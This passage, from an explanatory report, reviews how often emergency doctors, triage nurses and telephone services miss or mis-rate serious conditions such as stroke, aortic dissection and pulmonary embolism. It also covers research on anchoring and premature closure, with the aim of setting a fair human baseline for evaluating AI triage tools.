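| Subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) | 37,674 | 3.5% | 12% |
| Aortic dissection | 19,675 | 4.5% | 35% |
| Ruptured abdominal aortic aneurysm | 17,963 | 3.4% | 36% |

The two heart attack figures are similar because both come from look-backs, and the Medicare study is one of the five studies used to calculate the 1.5%. Most of the other figures in the last column come from studies that used a broader definition of a miss. Many of the stroke studies checked the records of people with confirmed strokes, including those who had been admitted with the wrong diagnosis. The aortic studies counted delayed diagnoses as well as missed ones.

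This makes the review's comparison between heart attack and stroke misleading. Its miss rates of 1.5% for heart attack and 17% for stroke imply that doctors miss strokes about eleven times as often, but the ratio is less than two in the Medicare study, which used one method for both. Emergency departments admitted 26% of heart attack patients with the wrong diagnosis in one study and 40% of stroke patients in another, which is also a ratio of less than two, although some of those strokes may have happened after admission.

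The low miss rate for heart attacks seems to be real if it means the share of patients sent home. A 1993 trial that followed up 99% of its patients found a rate of 2.1%, before today's more sensitive blood tests were available. But a wrong diagnosis can still harm patients who are admitted. Of the heart attack patients admitted with a different diagnosis, 17% had a cardiac catheterisation, a procedure to find and open blocked arteries, compared with 39% of those diagnosed correctly.

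Newman-Toker and colleagues say that doctors initially miss most of the other dangerous diseases 10% to 28% of the time, though their figure for aortic disease is higher. For blood clots in the lung, their figure is 20%. The 56% miss rate for spinal abscess is weaker evidence, because the study mixed emergency departments with ordinary clinics and the reviewers left it out of their formal analysis. An older study of emergency departments alone found a miss rate of 75%.

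### Why doctors miss rare diseases and unusual symptoms

In the review, rarer diseases tended to have higher miss rates. *Screening, Evaluation, and Early Management of Acute Aortic Dissection in the ED* puts aortic dissection at about 1 in 10,000 emergency patients, so a doctor may see only a few cases in a career. Among patients with chest pain, about one in 980 has a dissection, according to *Clinical recognition of acute aortic dissections*. Scanning all 980 would expose 979 people to unnecessary radiation and delay. But a doctor who scans only patients with the textbook signs will miss many dissections, because only a quarter of patients with a dissection have all of them.

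Heart attacks are the main exception to the pattern. They are common, and doctors can test for them with a heart tracing and a blood test. Doctors have no equally simple test for a stroke that causes only dizziness. A CT scan shows bleeding well but often misses a blocked artery, so a normal scan can be falsely reassuring. In a Canadian study of people sent home with an inner-ear diagnosis, 0.29% of those given a CT scan were in hospital with a stroke within 30 days, compared with 0.15% of similar patients who weren't scanned. Perhaps the doctors scanned the patients who worried them most and then trusted the result too much.

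Many patients with an emergency don't have its best-known symptom. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, 79% of patients with a major type of heart attack came in with chest pain, but only 48% of those with aortic dissection did. Of the patients with bleeding around the brain, 46% came in with a headache.

The miss rate can depend more on the symptom than on the disease. Doctors miss about 4% of strokes that cause weakness and an estimated 40% of those that cause dizziness. Stroke causes more than half of cases of sudden paralysis on one side of the body, but only 3% to 5% of cases of dizziness. Doctors are also more likely to miss a stroke in a young adult and appendicitis in an older one, because neither is a typical patient for the disease.

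The 40% figure is less certain than it looks. One supporting study, from Texas, found that doctors had missed 16 of the 46 strokes (35%) among 1,629 dizzy patients. *Vestibular syndromes, diagnosis and diagnostic errors in patients with dizziness*, which followed 662 patients after an emergency visit, found errors in only 18 of 132 strokes (14%) and 15 of 49 TIAs (31%). Its overall error rate excluded patients whose dizziness had no known cause, which may explain part of the gap, since a doctor who writes "cause unknown" hasn't recognised the stroke.

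Subtle symptoms also don't explain every miss. In the study of 119 spinal abscesses, doctors overlooked an average of 4.9 recognised warning signs, such as unexplained fever or worsening weakness, per misdiagnosed patient.

### Hospitals differ, and some admit more people

In one study in the AHRQ review, hospitals' miss rates for heart attacks ranged from 0% to 29%. In another, miss rates for bleeding around the brain ranged from 0% to 100% across 147 emergency departments. Much of this variation can be due to chance when hospitals see few cases. A hospital that misses two of seven heart attacks has a miss rate of 29%, and one that sees a single case of bleeding around the brain can only have a rate of 0% or 100%.

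But some of the variation is probably real. In a study of nearly 500,000 Canadians sent home after a visit for chest pain, those who went to busier departments were less likely to die or return with a heart problem within 30 days. The benefit levelled off at about 1,400 chest pain visits per department a year. Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues found that the odds of a probable missed stroke were 45% higher at non-teaching hospitals than at teaching hospitals.

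Hospitals also differ in how willing they are to admit people, and a Medicare study by Obermeyer and colleagues (2017) shows why this matters. It found that 0.12% of the patients sent home, or 12,375 people, died within a week. Newman-Toker and colleagues used this study to support their estimate of deaths. Counting deaths includes people who died before reaching a hospital again, whom a look-back from admissions would miss.

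Obermeyer and colleagues also divided the hospitals into five groups by the share of emergency patients they admitted. In the lowest group, 0.27% of the patients sent home died within a week, compared with 0.08% in the highest. The hospitals in the lowest group served healthier populations, so sicker patients can't easily explain their higher death rate.

If every hospital had matched the 0.08% rate, about 4,300 fewer of these patients would have died in the week after going home. The number of lives saved could have been smaller, because admitting more of the sickest patients reduces deaths among those sent home even if the admitted patients die on the ward instead. A hospital can also lower its miss rate by admitting more people who turn out to be fine.

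### Claims, incident reports and autopsies

Lawsuits and incident reports contain details that billing records lack, such as what the doctor thought and which test nobody ordered. In the largest US study of malpractice claims, clinical judgement played a part in 89% of claims about emergency diagnoses. Lawsuits and incident reports also show which errors do the most damage. Stroke, heart attack and aortic disease accounted for 28% of the serious harms in that study, and 15 diseases accounted for 68%.

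But the claims file can't give a miss rate, because it contains 2,273 errors and no record of how many patients with the same diseases were diagnosed correctly. The errors aren't a fair sample either. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that claims tend to involve more harmful errors, and that patients are more likely to sue if there is proof, such as an X-ray that another doctor can re-examine.

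Fractures top the lists of emergency errors in both US claims and UK incident reports, but doctors probably miss only about 1% of them. US emergency departments see 2 million fractures a year, so that rate would mean 20,000 missed fractures. At 5%, the highest rate the AHRQ reviewers consider plausible, it would be 100,000.

Benign inner-ear disease is the opposite case. The AHRQ reviewers' estimate of over 800,000 misdiagnoses a year is eight to forty times the number for fractures, but these disorders appear on none of the top-ten lists drawn from claims or incident reports. Few people sue over dizziness that goes away. In a recent trial, the emergency team correctly diagnosed 9 of 68 patients with such disorders, while a specialist working from a short history and recordings of eye movements got 50 right. (The error rate may be lower elsewhere. The study of 662 dizzy patients found errors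 in only 8 of 28 cases of the most common inner-ear disorder.)

The distortion affects dangerous diseases too. The reviewers estimate that US emergency departments miss about 200,000 strokes and TIAs a year, ten times the most likely figure for fractures. Yet the claims include 1.3 times as many fractures as strokes. A missed fracture would then be about 13 times as likely as a missed stroke to lead to a claim. Newman-Toker and colleagues suspect that patients seldom win when most doctors would have made the same mistake. If so, claims may understate misses most for the emergencies that doctors find hardest to diagnose.

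Autopsies can reveal diseases that nobody diagnosed in life. *Incidence of acute type A aortic dissection in emergency departments* counted 631 aortic dissections of the most dangerous type among 12.8 million emergency patients in Berlin. Autopsy results from six clinics suggested that about half of these dissections may go undetected, so the true number could be twice as high. *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome* found that Swedish emergency departments had missed 16 of 98 aortic emergencies (16%) at the first visit. That study began with recorded diagnoses, so it could not include patients who were never diagnosed.

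A miss rate based on autopsies counts only people who died, so it leaves out everyone who survived a wrong diagnosis. Hospitals also autopsy only some of the people who die. Finding a torn aorta at autopsy doesn't show that an emergency doctor had the chance to diagnose it.

### Why missed patients can seem to do better

Some studies have found that patients with a missed diagnosis did better than patients who were diagnosed correctly. In one study of clots in the veins that drain the brain, 29% of the correctly diagnosed patients had a poor outcome, compared with none of the misdiagnosed ones. This is because mild cases are harder to recognise than severe ones, and patients with mild cases are more likely to recover.

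Suppose 200 people have the same disease, half of them severely and half mildly. Doctors miss 10 of the severe cases and 50 of the mild ones. A miss raises the risk of death in both groups, from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 2% to 6% in mild ones. But of the 140 people with a correct diagnosis, 37 die (26%), and of the 60 whom doctors missed, only 8 die (13%). The missed patients seem to do better because most of them had mild disease.

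Measuring the harm from a missed diagnosis requires comparing patients who were equally ill when they arrived. When researchers did this for people with bleeding around the brain and mild early symptoms, those whom doctors had misdiagnosed had nearly four times the odds of a poor outcome. A Swiss stroke study that adjusted for severity also found much higher mortality after a miss. For aortic disease, a miss was associated with a 21% higher risk of death within 30 days in the raw figures, and with 83% higher odds of death in one study that adjusted for blood pressure on arrival and other factors.

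Judging a triage system by what happened to the patients it missed has the same problem. If most of them recovered, the system's mistakes may have been harmless, or it may have missed mild cases that prompt treatment would have kept from getting worse.

### Setting a human baseline

No single human miss rate can serve as a baseline for AI, because a baseline has to cover the same disease and count misses in the same way. An AI that missed 10% of strokes would look dangerous compared with the 1.5% miss rate for heart attacks, good compared with the 17% for strokes, and poor compared with the 4.1% in the Medicare study. The Medicare comparison would be unfair because that figure leaves out people admitted with the wrong diagnosis and those who never came back.

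A miss rate for doctors that is used to judge an AI also has to come from a similar mix of symptoms. Suppose doctors miss 4% of strokes with weakness and 40% of strokes with dizziness. On a test with equal numbers of each, they would miss 22%. On a test where 90% of the strokes caused weakness, they would miss 7.6%. An AI that missed 15% of both kinds would look safer than doctors on the first test and more dangerous on the second.

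## Audits of triage decisions by nurses and telephone services

Triage nurses and telephone advice line staff are the closest human comparison for a triage chatbot, because they also have to decide quickly and usually without test results.

### How auditors decide that a nurse was wrong

To choose between levels 3, 4 and 5 on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a nurse has to predict how many kinds of resource the visit will need. The Emergency Nurses Association has detailed rules for that count. Three blood tests count as one resource, because they are all laboratory work, but a blood test and an X-ray count as two. Tablets, crutches and splints don't count. The nurse therefore has to predict both how sick the patient is and what a doctor will order.

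An audit compares those predictions with what happened. For the largest one, Sax and colleagues had five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses rank treatments by how critical they were. The top group is lifesaving treatment within an hour of arrival, such as a ventilator, a transfusion or a transfer to intensive care. The second group includes the same treatments after the first hour, along with some urgent drugs. The table calls both groups "critical treatment". A computer searched each patient's record, counted the resources, and applied these rules:

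| Level the nurse chose | Under-triage if the patient | Over-triage if the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | used fewer than two resources and had no critical treatment |
| 2 | had lifesaving treatment within an hour | used fewer than two resources |
| 3 | had any critical treatment | used fewer than two resources |
| 4 | used two or more resources, went into hospital, or had any listed treatment | used no resources |
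| 5 | used any resource, went into hospital, or had any listed treatment | (not possible) |

The team adjusted the program's rules using more than 400 records. Clinicians who couldn't see the program's results then reviewed another 200 records and agreed with the program 96% of the time. So the program is good at reproducing what clinicians conclude from a finished record, but that can differ from what a nurse should have concluded during triage.

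Some of the audit's verdicts have little to do with the nurse. Suppose she gives level 2 to a man with a heart attack. Her rating counts as too low if the hospital gets him to the catheterisation laboratory in 50 minutes, because he has then had lifesaving treatment within an hour, but as correct if the hospital takes 70 minutes. A patient who needed only stitches and rightly got level 4 would also look over-triaged, because stitches count as a resource on the ESI but the computer couldn't reliably find them in the records.

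The rules also can't detect an emergency that the whole department missed. If a dizzy woman with a stroke gets level 3, has a blood test and a scan, and goes home with an inner-ear diagnosis, her record shows two resources and no critical treatment, so the computer would count her triage as correct.

### Results from 21 Californian hospitals

Sax and colleagues applied the rules to 5.3 million adult visits to Kaiser Permanente emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. Nurses had chosen the wrong triage level in 32.2% of all visits, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%.

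Many of these errors were minor. About a quarter of the over-triaged patients were rated level 2 or 3 and then went home without using any resources. The researchers considered a third of the under-triage errors "meaningful", mainly those involving patients at level 3 or 4 who later had critical treatment. These meaningful errors occurred in 57,794 visits, or 1.1% of the total.

The sensitivity of 66% means that nurses had placed 66% of the patients who received critical treatment at level 1 or 2. The patients they placed lower included people in septic shock at level 3 and people at level 4 whose strokes needed clot-dissolving drugs. Nurses did better with the sickest patients. About 28,000 people had lifesaving treatment within an hour, and nurses had placed 39% of them at level 1 and 47% at level 2, a total of 86%. The overall figure is lower because it includes a much larger group who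 had their treatment later or needed only an urgent drug.

One such drug is a concentrated sugar solution for low blood sugar. It accounts for 11,984 of the patients at level 3, about a fifth of meaningful under-triage. More than half of them were taking insulin or tablets that lower blood sugar. Very low blood sugar is an emergency, but some of these patients may have arrived with a safe level that dropped while they waited. Sax and colleagues suggest that a level 2 rating might have led to earlier glucose checks and food.

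Nurses under-triaged 4.0% of Black patients and 3.1% of white patients. After adjustment for age, illness, vital signs and other factors, the risk was still 18.5% higher for Black patients. It was also about 30% higher for people taking insulin or similar drugs and 37% higher for people who had recently been in intensive care. Nurses both under-triaged and over-triaged men, younger adults and people arriving at night or at weekends more often. Under-triage rates varied threefold between hospitals.

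Doctors may be responsible for some of these differences, because the audit compares nurses' decisions with what doctors did next. If doctors order fewer tests for Black patients, more of those patients will look over-triaged. But that can't explain why Black patients had more under-triage, since fewer treatments on record would make under-triage harder to find.

### Why other audits give different rates

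*Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) covers 96,071 visits to a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. The treating physician entered a second ESI level at the end of each visit, knowing what had happened. The researchers treated that level as correct. They merged the five levels into three tiers (1–2, 3 and 4–5), so a mix-up between levels 4 and 5 didn't count as an error.

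By this standard, the nurses were wrong at 17% of visits, about half the Californian rate. Under-triage affected about 8.8% of visits and over-triage 8.3%, whereas in California over-triage was nearly nine times as common as under-triage. The hospitals and patients differed, but a physician reviewing a whole visit may also classify fewer decisions as errors than a computer that counts resources.

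Hindsight doesn't explain every error in the Brazilian data. Patients whose heart rate was below 50 or at least 130, or whose oxygen level was very low, had more than twice the odds of wrongly getting level 3. These measurements were taken at triage, so the nurses could have acted on them.

Hinson and colleagues also found more under-triage among older patients, while Sax and colleagues found less. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, shows how both patterns can appear in the same hospital. The study covered 418,025 visits to a Boston emergency department. Among patients who died in hospital or entered intensive care within 24 hours, nurses had given level 3, 4 or 5 to a smaller share of those aged 80 and over (11.1%) than of those under 65 (14.0%). But critical illness is much more common in old age, so these misses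 made up a larger share of all visits by the older group (1.42%) than by the younger one (0.55%).

Across all ages, the Boston nurses recognised 88% of critically ill patients, compared with 66% in California. The Boston nurses weren't necessarily better at triage, because Nguyen's definition of critical illness was different and they gave level 1 or 2 to more than twice as large a share of their patients. Giving more patients these levels catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms.

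*The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* (VatanKhah, Malekzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme example from Mashhad, Iran, where nurses treated nearly all of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness as urgent.

| Patients | What counted as an emergency | Rated level 1 or 2 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults at 21 Californian hospitals | Critical treatment in the emergency department | 18% | 66% | 83% |
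| Adults at one Boston hospital | Death in hospital, or intensive care within 24 hours | 39% | 88% | 64% |
| Chest pain or breathlessness in Mashhad | Admission to intensive or cardiac care | 94% | 95% | 6% |

Nurses in Mashhad put 95 of 101 patients without an emergency in the two urgent levels, so specificity, the share correctly left out of those levels, was about 6%. They missed only two of the 44 patients who needed intensive or cardiac care, but VatanKhah and colleagues counted two-thirds of all the nurses' decisions as wrong. Many of the false alarms were probably sensible, because a heart attack can be impossible to rule out at the triage desk when a patient has chest pain.

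Pooling studies doesn't remove these differences. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, combined 27 studies of 510,777 patients and estimated a sensitivity of about 82% for both early death and admission to intensive care. But sensitivity for death ranged from 46% to 100% across the individual studies. Most were single-hospital studies at teaching hospitals, and some covered only older people or patients with cancer or sepsis. Wandl and colleagues say there is no generally accepted standard for who needed urgent treatment, so researchers use death and intensive care as substitutes.

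Those substitutes are also flawed because good triage can prevent them. Suppose 100 people arrive with a serious infection, and the nurse recognises 80. Prompt treatment keeps half of the 80 out of intensive care, but 16 of the 20 she missed end up there. An audit that counts only intensive care admissions as emergencies will find 56, of which she recognised 40, and put her sensitivity at 71% instead of 80%. The bias can also make triage look more accurate than it is. Hinson and colleagues cite evidence that the triage level influences whether doctors admit a patient, so an urgent rating may contribute to the admission that later seems to confirm it.

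Audits of children's triage disagree even more. The Californian team studied more than a million visits in *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*. According to the medical news site MDedge, they judged only 34.1% of the ratings correct, with 58.5% over-triage and 7.4% under-triage. Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, found much the same split in 74,564 visits for behavioural health problems, with 57% over-triage and 8% under-triage. But *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, which compared nurses with a physician who rated the same children, reports under-triage of 34.5%. (Its table of individual ratings gives 27%, which is still more than three times the Californian rate.)

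None of the large adult audits tests the current version of the scale, which came out in 2023. Nguyen's data end in 2019, and Sax and colleagues' data end in 2020. The Emergency Nurses Association describes the method as fundamentally unchanged, but the new version drops two questions from the step that identifies high-risk patients. Nurses in crowded departments had been basing the level on whether a bed was free instead of on how sick the patient was. If that habit caused much of the under-triage, the new version may do better. Sax and colleagues warn against applying their results to the new version.

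### How much a wrong level delays care

A nurse's rating determines a patient's place in the queue, but other staff can correct it. In *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) used the same 5.3 million Californian visits to measure delays. Under-triaged patients with serious illness waited an average of 8 minutes longer for care than similar patients who were triaged correctly. The difference is surprisingly small, though the average could hide some much longer waits.

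How much under-triage delays care depends on the disease. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, nurses rated 16% of patients with a major type of heart attack as level 3, but under-triage made less than a minute's difference to how soon staff ordered a heart tracing. Every hospital required triage nurses to arrange a tracing quickly for anyone who might be having a heart attack. There was no similar rule for patients with a torn aorta. When nurses under-triaged them, doctors ordered the chest scan about 9 minutes later and drugs to slow the heart about 18 minutes later, and the patients spent 64 minutes longer in the department. The study included only patients whose disease the emergency department eventually diagnosed, so it can't show how often a low rating contributed to a missed diagnosis.

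That study also found a flaw in the computer's rules. Reviewers who checked a sample of records agreed with fewer than half of the computer's over-triage verdicts. Some patients had correctly been assigned level 1 but passed through the emergency department too quickly to receive critical treatment there, so the computer counted them as over-triaged. The problem may be rarer among ordinary patients, but it shows that a check of 200 records from a mix of patients can miss errors concentrated among the sickest.

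### Triage by telephone

Telephone triage is closer to what a chatbot does than in-person triage is, because the nurse or call handler can't see the patient or take a pulse. Many countries use it to decide who needs a doctor at night or at weekends. The person answering may be a GP, a nurse or a non-clinician, depending on the service, and may use software that suggests questions and a level of urgency.

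The main systematic review, *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (2011), counted a call as unsafe if the advice could have harmed the patient by underestimating the urgency or failing to refer them. Across ten studies of ordinary calls, 97% were safe. In five studies of real patients with highly urgent problems, 89% of calls were safe, or 93% without the worst-performing study.

These studies of real calls counted over-triage as safe. Emergencies are rare, so the 97% figure is weak evidence of how many the services caught.

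The results were far worse when researchers used simulated patients, people who phone with a scripted problem without revealing that it is a test. In ten such studies, all using high-risk cases, 46% of calls were safe. Individual studies ranged from 9% to 100%, so the narrow confidence interval (43% to 50%) makes that figure look more precise than it is. Six of the ten took place in emergency departments and urgent care centres, whereas the review was mainly about out-of-hours GP services.

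Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008), in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, used simulated patients to test 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres against standards agreed in advance. An editorial about the study, *Telephone triage in out of hours call centres*, reports that the outcome was appropriate in 58% of calls and that staff underestimated the urgency in 41%. GPs did little better than staff with less training.

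Part of the gap between 89% and 46% probably comes from how researchers score the calls. A scripted case has one correct answer, and any less urgent advice counts as a failure. Reviewers of a real call may accept several decisions as reasonable, and knowing how the patient fared may influence them. The scripts may also be harder than typical emergencies. A chatbot test that uses written high-risk cases is more like the scripted calls, so comparing the chatbot's score with the 97% for ordinary calls would make it look much worse than it should.

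In *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage*, Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues had 24 experienced physicians listen to recordings of real rather than scripted calls, made in Denmark in 2016. The physicians found clinically relevant under-triage in 44 of 806 randomly chosen calls (5.5%) and in 32 of 405 calls (7.9%) about patients aged 30 or over with abdominal pain, a group the researchers classed as high-risk. Most patients in that group don't have an emergency, so the 7.9% isn't the share of emergencies that were missed.

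One of the two Danish services used nurses with decision software, and the other used GPs without it. In the high-risk calls, the nurses under-triaged about half as often as the GPs but over-triaged about four times as often. The study can't separate the effect of the software from that of the nurses' training or working conditions. Only one physician judged each call, and the physicians may have favoured decisions like their own, which would make the nurses' advantage on under-triage look smaller than it was. Under-triage was about twice as common at night (13.2%) as during the day and evening (6.4%), perhaps because staff were tired or had fewer appointments to offer.

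Bad telephone advice doesn't always lead to harm, because callers can ignore it. In one study in the 2011 review, about a third of the people a service had told to look after themselves went to a GP anyway, and the GPs sent some of them on to an emergency department. Most illnesses get worse slowly enough for callers to get a second opinion, but a caller with a stroke may not have time.

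## Experiments on anchoring and premature closure

An audit can show that a doctor sent home a patient with a stroke, but not what the doctor was thinking. Researchers who study doctors' reasoning often blame such errors on two habits, anchoring and premature closure. Anchoring means holding on to an early impression and adjusting it too little when new information arrives. Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before anyone has verified it, and no longer considering others.

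### A breathless man with a clot in his lung

Suppose a 72-year-old man with long-standing heart failure comes to an emergency department short of breath. This time the cause is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. The triage nurse types "shortness of breath, heart failure" as the reason for his visit, and the doctor reads that before she meets him.

She expects to find fluid on his lungs, the usual reason why people with heart failure become breathless. But he tells her that it hurts to breathe in, and she sees that one of his calves is swollen. Both findings point towards a clot. Suppose that 1 in 100 patients like him has a clot, and that the two findings together multiply the odds by 12:

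odds of a clot = 1/99 × 12 = 12/99, a probability of about 11%

If she has anchored on heart failure, she will notice the findings but give them too little weight. She might attribute the pain to coughing and the calf finding to the leg swelling that heart failure often causes, and raise her own estimate only to 2%. She then orders a test for BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. The level is high, which fits heart failure, but a clot can also raise it. She prescribes a drug to clear the fluid, writes "heart failure" in his notes and admits him. This is premature closure because she stopped looking without ordering a test that could have ruled out a clot. The ward doctors will probably start from her diagnosis.

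Either error can happen without the other. A doctor who underestimates the chance of a clot may order a scan anyway, to be safe. Another may weigh every finding correctly, conclude that heart failure is the most likely cause, and stop investigating even though a clot is still a real possibility.

### Heart failure in the triage note

In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) looked for this pattern in 108,019 emergency visits to 104 US hospitals and clinics for military veterans between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had diagnosed heart failure and were short of breath, but the reason for the visit recorded at triage included heart failure in only 4.1% of visits, or about 4,400.

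| | Heart failure in the triage note | Heart failure not in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Given a BNP test | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Lung clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Lung clot diagnosed within 30 days, including in the emergency department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

These figures allow for differences in age, medical history, pulse and other factors. Ly and colleagues also compared visits to the same doctor, so differences in how careful doctors are at different hospitals can't alone explain the gap.

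Doctors tested about a third fewer patients for clots when the note included heart failure, yet about as many of those patients turned out to have one within a month. Dividing the fourth row by the fifth suggests that emergency doctors found only 7% of the eventual clots in this group, compared with 21% in the other. (Both shares are low, perhaps because ward doctors found many of the clots and others formed after the visit.)

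The evidence about testing is much firmer than the evidence about delayed diagnosis. Around 360 of the patients with heart failure in their notes had a clot test, but only about two had a clot diagnosed in the emergency department. The adjusted difference of 0.15 percentage points amounts to about seven delayed diagnoses in eight years. The 30-day comparison is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that ranges from a fifth fewer clots in these patients than in the others to a third more. If they did have fewer, some of the drop in testing was reasonable.

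Nurses didn't choose the wording at random either. The patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had been ill for longer and had fewer signs of a clot, such as a fast pulse or a previous clot. A smaller sample of closely matched patients gave similar results, but the records left out some things a doctor would notice, such as swelling in both legs. A patient may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that it felt like his usual heart failure, so the doctor may have reacted to him rather than the note. Ly and colleagues acknowledge this, and think that anchoring probably accounts for only a small part of all delayed diagnoses.

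Whether this is anchoring is also debatable. In the original experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, an arbitrary number could shift people's estimates, whereas heart failure is relevant to why someone is breathless. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) accepted two critics' point that earlier research had used numerical anchors, and agreed that controlled experiments would be useful. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes anchoring as affecting how people weigh information, not which information they look for. By that definition, ordering more BNP tests and fewer clot tests looks at least partly like confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for what one already believes.

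### How knowing the outcome affects reviewers

Ly and colleagues could count tests, so they didn't have to judge what any doctor had been thinking. Research on premature closure has mostly relied on reviewers to infer doctors' thinking afterwards.

The best-known study is Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*. They analysed 100 errors involving internists, who specialise in adult medicine, using medical records and, where possible, interviews with the doctors. They found no fault in seven cases and counted 548 contributing factors in the other 93, or nearly six per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the errors, and system problems such as poor communication contributed to 65%, so about 46 cases involved both. Premature closure was the most common cause, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

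But a common feature of errors isn't necessarily what caused them. All 100 cases were errors, so Graber and colleagues couldn't check how often doctors had settled on a diagnosis early and been right. If the next breathless man with heart failure really does have fluid on his lungs, a doctor who assumes so without checking has settled just as early, but nobody will review the case.

The reviewers also knew how the cases had ended. Ninety of the 100 patients were injured and 33 died. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested how much knowing the outcome matters. They gave 37 physicians a list of biases to look for in eight written cases, each with two about equally likely diagnoses. The outcome implied that the doctor had been right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half.

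The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. Their agreement about which biases were present was no better than chance, or barely better (kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0 to 0.044).

Other lists of common biases have similar weaknesses. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, the physicians put anchoring first and premature closure second, but they were judging their own errors and choosing from ten biases the researchers offered. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* cites a study that also found anchoring was the most common bias, in decisions about patients who moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care within 48 hours. Those patients had already got worse, which could have made the earlier decisions look more biased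 than they were.

### Experiments that mislead doctors on purpose

Laboratory experiments avoid much of this problem because researchers decide in advance what will mislead the doctor. In one experiment, they added artificial nodules to chest scans and found that radiologists who had spotted one abnormality could miss a second. This resembles premature closure, except that the radiologists' first finding was correct.

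Several other experiments concern availability bias, the tendency to choose a diagnosis that comes easily to mind. In two of them, physicians studied a set of cases or read about a disease, then diagnosed new patients, some of whom looked similar but had something else. The physicians were more likely to misdiagnose these patients with the earlier disease. A similar setup with heart tracings reduced accuracy substantially. However, in two dermatology experiments, seeing an earlier example of the same disease helped doctors recognise it.

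AHRQ PSNet's *Raising awareness of cognitive biases during diagnostic reasoning* summarises an experiment in which students were less likely to reach the right diagnosis when a written case contained a prominent distracting detail. The experience also made them more willing to accept that cognitive bias exists.

Some attempts to induce a bias have failed or nearly failed. Researchers who changed the framing of eight cases found a small effect on judgements of prognosis in only two. Another team found little sign that experts ignored how common different diseases are.

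There is also little of this research. A 2015 review found 213 studies of cognitive bias in health care, but only 15 dealt with diagnostic errors. Those 15 covered seven biases, while medical writers have named at least 38. Experiments can show that doctors are capable of these mistakes, but not how often they make them at work, because the researchers picked cases likely to fool doctors.

### Trials of remedies

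In three trials, participants told to work as fast as possible were as accurate as those told to be careful and systematic, which is evidence against the idea that errors come from hasty thinking. In another study, correct diagnoses took less time than wrong ones, probably because harder cases take longer. Severe time pressure did cause novices to make more errors, but the researchers kept telling them that they were falling behind, so anxiety may have contributed.

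Teaching doctors and students to recognise specific biases has done no better. Only three trials of such training measured its effect on diagnosis. Two involved medical students on emergency rotations and one involved trainee family doctors, and none found an improvement. In a separate one-year course, trainees became better at defining biases on a written test. When they watched videos containing eight biases, they spotted 2.56 on average. The researchers didn't test whether the course improved their diagnoses.

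In *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, Ely, Graber and Croskerry recommend checklists like those airline pilots use. The content of the checklist seems to matter. In one trial, a list of 25 possible diagnoses for the case improved accuracy significantly, but a list of questions about the doctor's thinking, such as whether they had considered the flaws of mental shortcuts, didn't. Seeing "pulmonary embolism" on a list of causes of breathlessness would probably help the doctor treating the breathless man more than a reminder not to anchor.

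The most promising remedy is structured reflection. The doctor returns to the case, writes down its features and looks for any that don't fit the working diagnosis. She then lists other possible diagnoses, checks the evidence for and against each, and changes her mind if necessary. In one experiment, researchers used earlier cases to mislead trainee doctors, then had them reflect this way. Reflection consistently improved their accuracy.

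Reflection doesn't help everyone, though. In one experiment it helped trainee doctors only with complex cases and medical students only with simple ones. Presumably the trainees could solve the simple cases without it, and the students didn't know enough to solve the complex ones. A large trial of a similar method, with students, trainees and senior doctors, found no overall benefit. In two other studies, accuracy rose sharply, but participants also received more clinical information during the reflection phase, which may explain the improvement.

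In most of these experiments, the researchers told people when to reflect, whereas at work doctors have to realise for themselves that something may be wrong. One team let trainees choose which of their cases to look at again. About half of the cases contained errors, and the trainees were more likely to revisit those, but they changed their diagnosis in only 8% of them. Doctors' confidence may not be a reliable warning either. It didn't predict which diagnoses were wrong among the 755 patients in the Bern study. The only predictor was the doctor's judgement that the patient's symptoms were unusual for the diagnosis, which roughly tripled the odds of an error.

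Ly and colleagues suggest changing what doctors see first, for instance by showing them the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis. A hospital could test this by randomly hiding diagnoses in triage notes until the doctor has examined the patient. But most people with heart failure who become breathless don't have a clot, and hiding their diagnosis would make it harder for doctors to treat them quickly.

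### Biased thinking or gaps in knowledge

Researchers have long disagreed about what causes diagnostic errors, and the disappointing results of bias training have added to the dispute. Ely and colleagues attribute many of these errors to biases and mental shortcuts that fail. Other researchers, including Geoffrey Norman, one of Zwaan's co-authors, think gaps in knowledge matter more.

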